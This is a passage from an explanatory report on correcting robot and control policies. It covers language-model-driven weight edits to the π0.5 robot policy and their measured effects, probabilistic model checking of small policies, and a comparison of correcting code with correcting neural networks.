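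The edit changed about 450 million values, or 13.4 per cent of the network. A more compact version needs 0.16 per cent of the full policy's storage space, but it still changes 7.4 per cent of the values when applied.

The edit also had unpredicted effects. Success at picking up eyeglasses doubled from 22 to 44 of 64 runs, and success at putting a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Putting the cube to the right of the bowl still never worked. The researchers found no significant harm on other tasks, but they tested most of them with 32 runs, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more.

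The choice of layers also mattered. In a new test where the unedited policy scored 5 of 64, the original edit scored 55. The same correction applied to the part of the policy that produces movements scored 20. A simple version applied to the final output layer scored 0, because the gripper usually closed before the arm had reached anything.

### Seven editors, seven faults

Abbas and Seraj also assigned one robot task to each of seven separate sessions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model. These editors had no information about the main edit or each other. Each had 96 practice runs and could test at most two edits, then had to submit either an edit or the unedited policy. The table shows the results on 64 starts that the editors had not seen.

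| Task | Main fault | Values changed | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube then banana in bowl | Drops the cube early | 1,024 | 11 | 27 |
| Pick up eyeglasses | Lifts them too little | 3,072 | 18 | 27 |
| Mustard into left bin | Bottle slips from the grip | 4,094 | 8 | 11 |
| Cube left of bowl | Puts the cube behind the bowl | Submitted unedited policy | – | – |
| Stack three cubes | Closes the empty gripper above the stack | Submitted unedited policy | – | – |
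| Stack yellow block on red | Goes for a similar-looking object | Submitted unedited policy | – | – |
| Pick up flat box | Cannot grasp or hold the box | Submitted unedited policy | – | – |

Only the gain on the first task was statistically significant. The editor for that task replayed early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the robot kept its grip every time. The editor then changed the output that controls the gripper, but only for states resembling an early release.

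This edit repaired 22 failures and broke 6 of the 11 successes. The second figure probably overstates the damage, because about a third of the outcomes changed when the researchers reran policies with unchanged weights from the same starts. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs the first time and 8 of 16 the second.

After the main test, the editor for the three-cube stack got more time. Its new edit, of 3,072 values, targeted the moments when the empty gripper closed on air above the first two cubes. These closures fell from 73 to 5 in 32 practice runs. But successes rose only from 16 to 17 in those runs and from 35 to 39 in 64 test runs, increases that could be due to chance. The robot made the right decision but still couldn't place the third cube precisely. Abbas and Seraj conclude that the edit fixed a wrong decision but could not supply a missing skill. They recommend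 editing when the network already does the right thing for some inputs, and training when it does so for none.

IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news article on the blog post by Takehi and colleagues, reports a similar limit in language models. Astra weakened one small model's tendency to keep repeating itself until it ran out of space, which raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. A second model rarely had this problem, and its score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent.

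Coelho and Solowjow's results suggest that weight edits can add simple movements. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite about 6,000 weights around nearly unused neurons in versions of π0.5, so that the neurons respond to a recognisable failure and move the arm to correct it. For example, when a hammer misses its block, the edit nudges the hammer towards the block, which would take an ordinary "if" statement in code.

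The edits raised success from 56.5 to 70.5 per cent on the hammer task, from 87.3 to 96.7 per cent on pressing a bell, and from 67.7 to 84.4 per cent on the basket task. Edits for two other tasks did not significantly improve success. The hammer edit took four attempts, and the final version still turned 13 successes into failures while fixing 41 failures. A small push in the right direction is also a much simpler skill than placing a third cube on a stack.

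### What formal verification adds

Test runs cover only some states. Formal verification proves a statement about all of them, and for a small program the proof can be short. In the DiPRL program for CartPole, let s be

0.31·cart_position + 2.1·cart_velocity + 6.6·pole_angle + 2.3·pole_velocity.

The program pushes left if s is below −0.16 and right otherwise. Mirroring the state reverses the sign of s. The program therefore pushes in opposite directions in a state and its mirror image, as it should, except when s is between −0.16 and 0.16, where it pushes right both times. This reasoning covers infinitely many states, which no set of test runs could do.

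Replacing the constant −0.16 with zero would limit the problem to states where s is exactly zero. But the proof concerns only single actions, so we would also need a model of how the cart and pole move to determine whether the edited program would still keep the pole up.

Probabilistic model checking verifies whole runs of a policy, using a model that gives a finite set of states and the probability of each next state after each action. Starting from the first state, the checker looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It then computes, up to small numerical errors, the probability that a run meets a stated requirement.

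Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this method on small neural policies whose weights a language model had written. One policy controlled a taxi that had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. The first version met this requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. After the language model revised the weights, the policy chose optimally in 98.4 per cent of states but met the requirement with probability 0. After one round of feedback from the checker, the language model restored this probability to 1. A revised policy can therefore choose optimally in nearly every state and still fail every time, if the few remaining states lie on the taxi's route.

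The checker needs only the policy's action in each state, so it could check an edited program in the same way. Code therefore has no advantage in this kind of verification, although short proofs like the CartPole one are much harder for large networks.

Model checking is limited to small environments. The largest one Gross checked had 16,496 states. Lunar Lander has six continuous readings and two leg contacts, so dividing each continuous reading into just 100 steps would give 100⁶ × 4, or 4 trillion, combinations. A model-checking result also applies only to the stated requirement. Gross checked whether six taxi policies that were certain to complete two jobs would also complete a third. Four were certain to complete it, but the other two never did.

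### Code and neural policies compared

Mini and colleagues changed a network's behaviour by setting a single number, so people can correct at least some neural policies by hand, as they can with code. The table compares corrections to programs and networks more broadly.

| | Policy program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Locality of the change | An edited branch directly affects only the states that reach it. A shared constant can affect many more. | An edited word affects only instructions that contain it. Edits to other layers can affect any input, and retraining can change every weight. |
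| Foreseeing the effect | Often possible for the next action, but rarely for a whole run. | Mostly by trial and error, except where the network never reads the edited weights. |
| Checking afterwards | Test runs, model checking in small environments, and short proofs for simple conditions. | Test runs and model checking in small environments. Proofs are practical mainly for small networks. |
| Skill needed | Programming and knowledge of the task, or the ability to describe the fault to a language model. | Retraining needs examples or judgements. Direct edits need access to the network and either expertise or a capable language model. |
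| Range of tasks | Tasks in which the program receives usable readings. | Also tasks that start from raw images and free text. Direct edits work best when the policy already has the skill. |

Language models did most of the work in the weight-editing studies, which can be expensive. Abbas and Seraj spent about $632 on one editor meant to fix the stacking of a yellow block on a red one, but none of its edits helped.

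A robot that works from camera images usually needs a learned vision module, even if its policy is written in code. The program might call `find("yellow block")` and move the arm to the position it returns. If the module returns the position of a Rubik's cube with a yellow face, the robot grabs the wrong object even though the code is correct. Editing the code can't repair the module, and a program that receives only the module's output can't distinguish two images that produce the same output. A programmer can work around the fault if other information is available, for example by rejecting objects with several colours.

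π0.5 made the same error in Abbas and Seraj's stacking task, and weight edits did not fix it. The part of the network that reads images could tell the block from the Rubik's cube, but the part that moves the arm barely used the difference. Three edits that strengthened this signal each scored 21 of 64, compared with 28 for the unedited policy.

None of these studies of activation and weight edits also tried to correct a program with the same fault. Zhu's driving study comes closest to that comparison, but nobody in it edited code or weights directly, and only the group with programs could give instructions.

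To compare programs and networks directly, researchers could take a program with a known fault, such as the CartPole override, and train a network to copy it, fault included. One group would correct the program and another the network, with equal time and access to the same language model. The researchers could then compare the shares of states that each correction fixed and disturbed, as suggested for hand edits.
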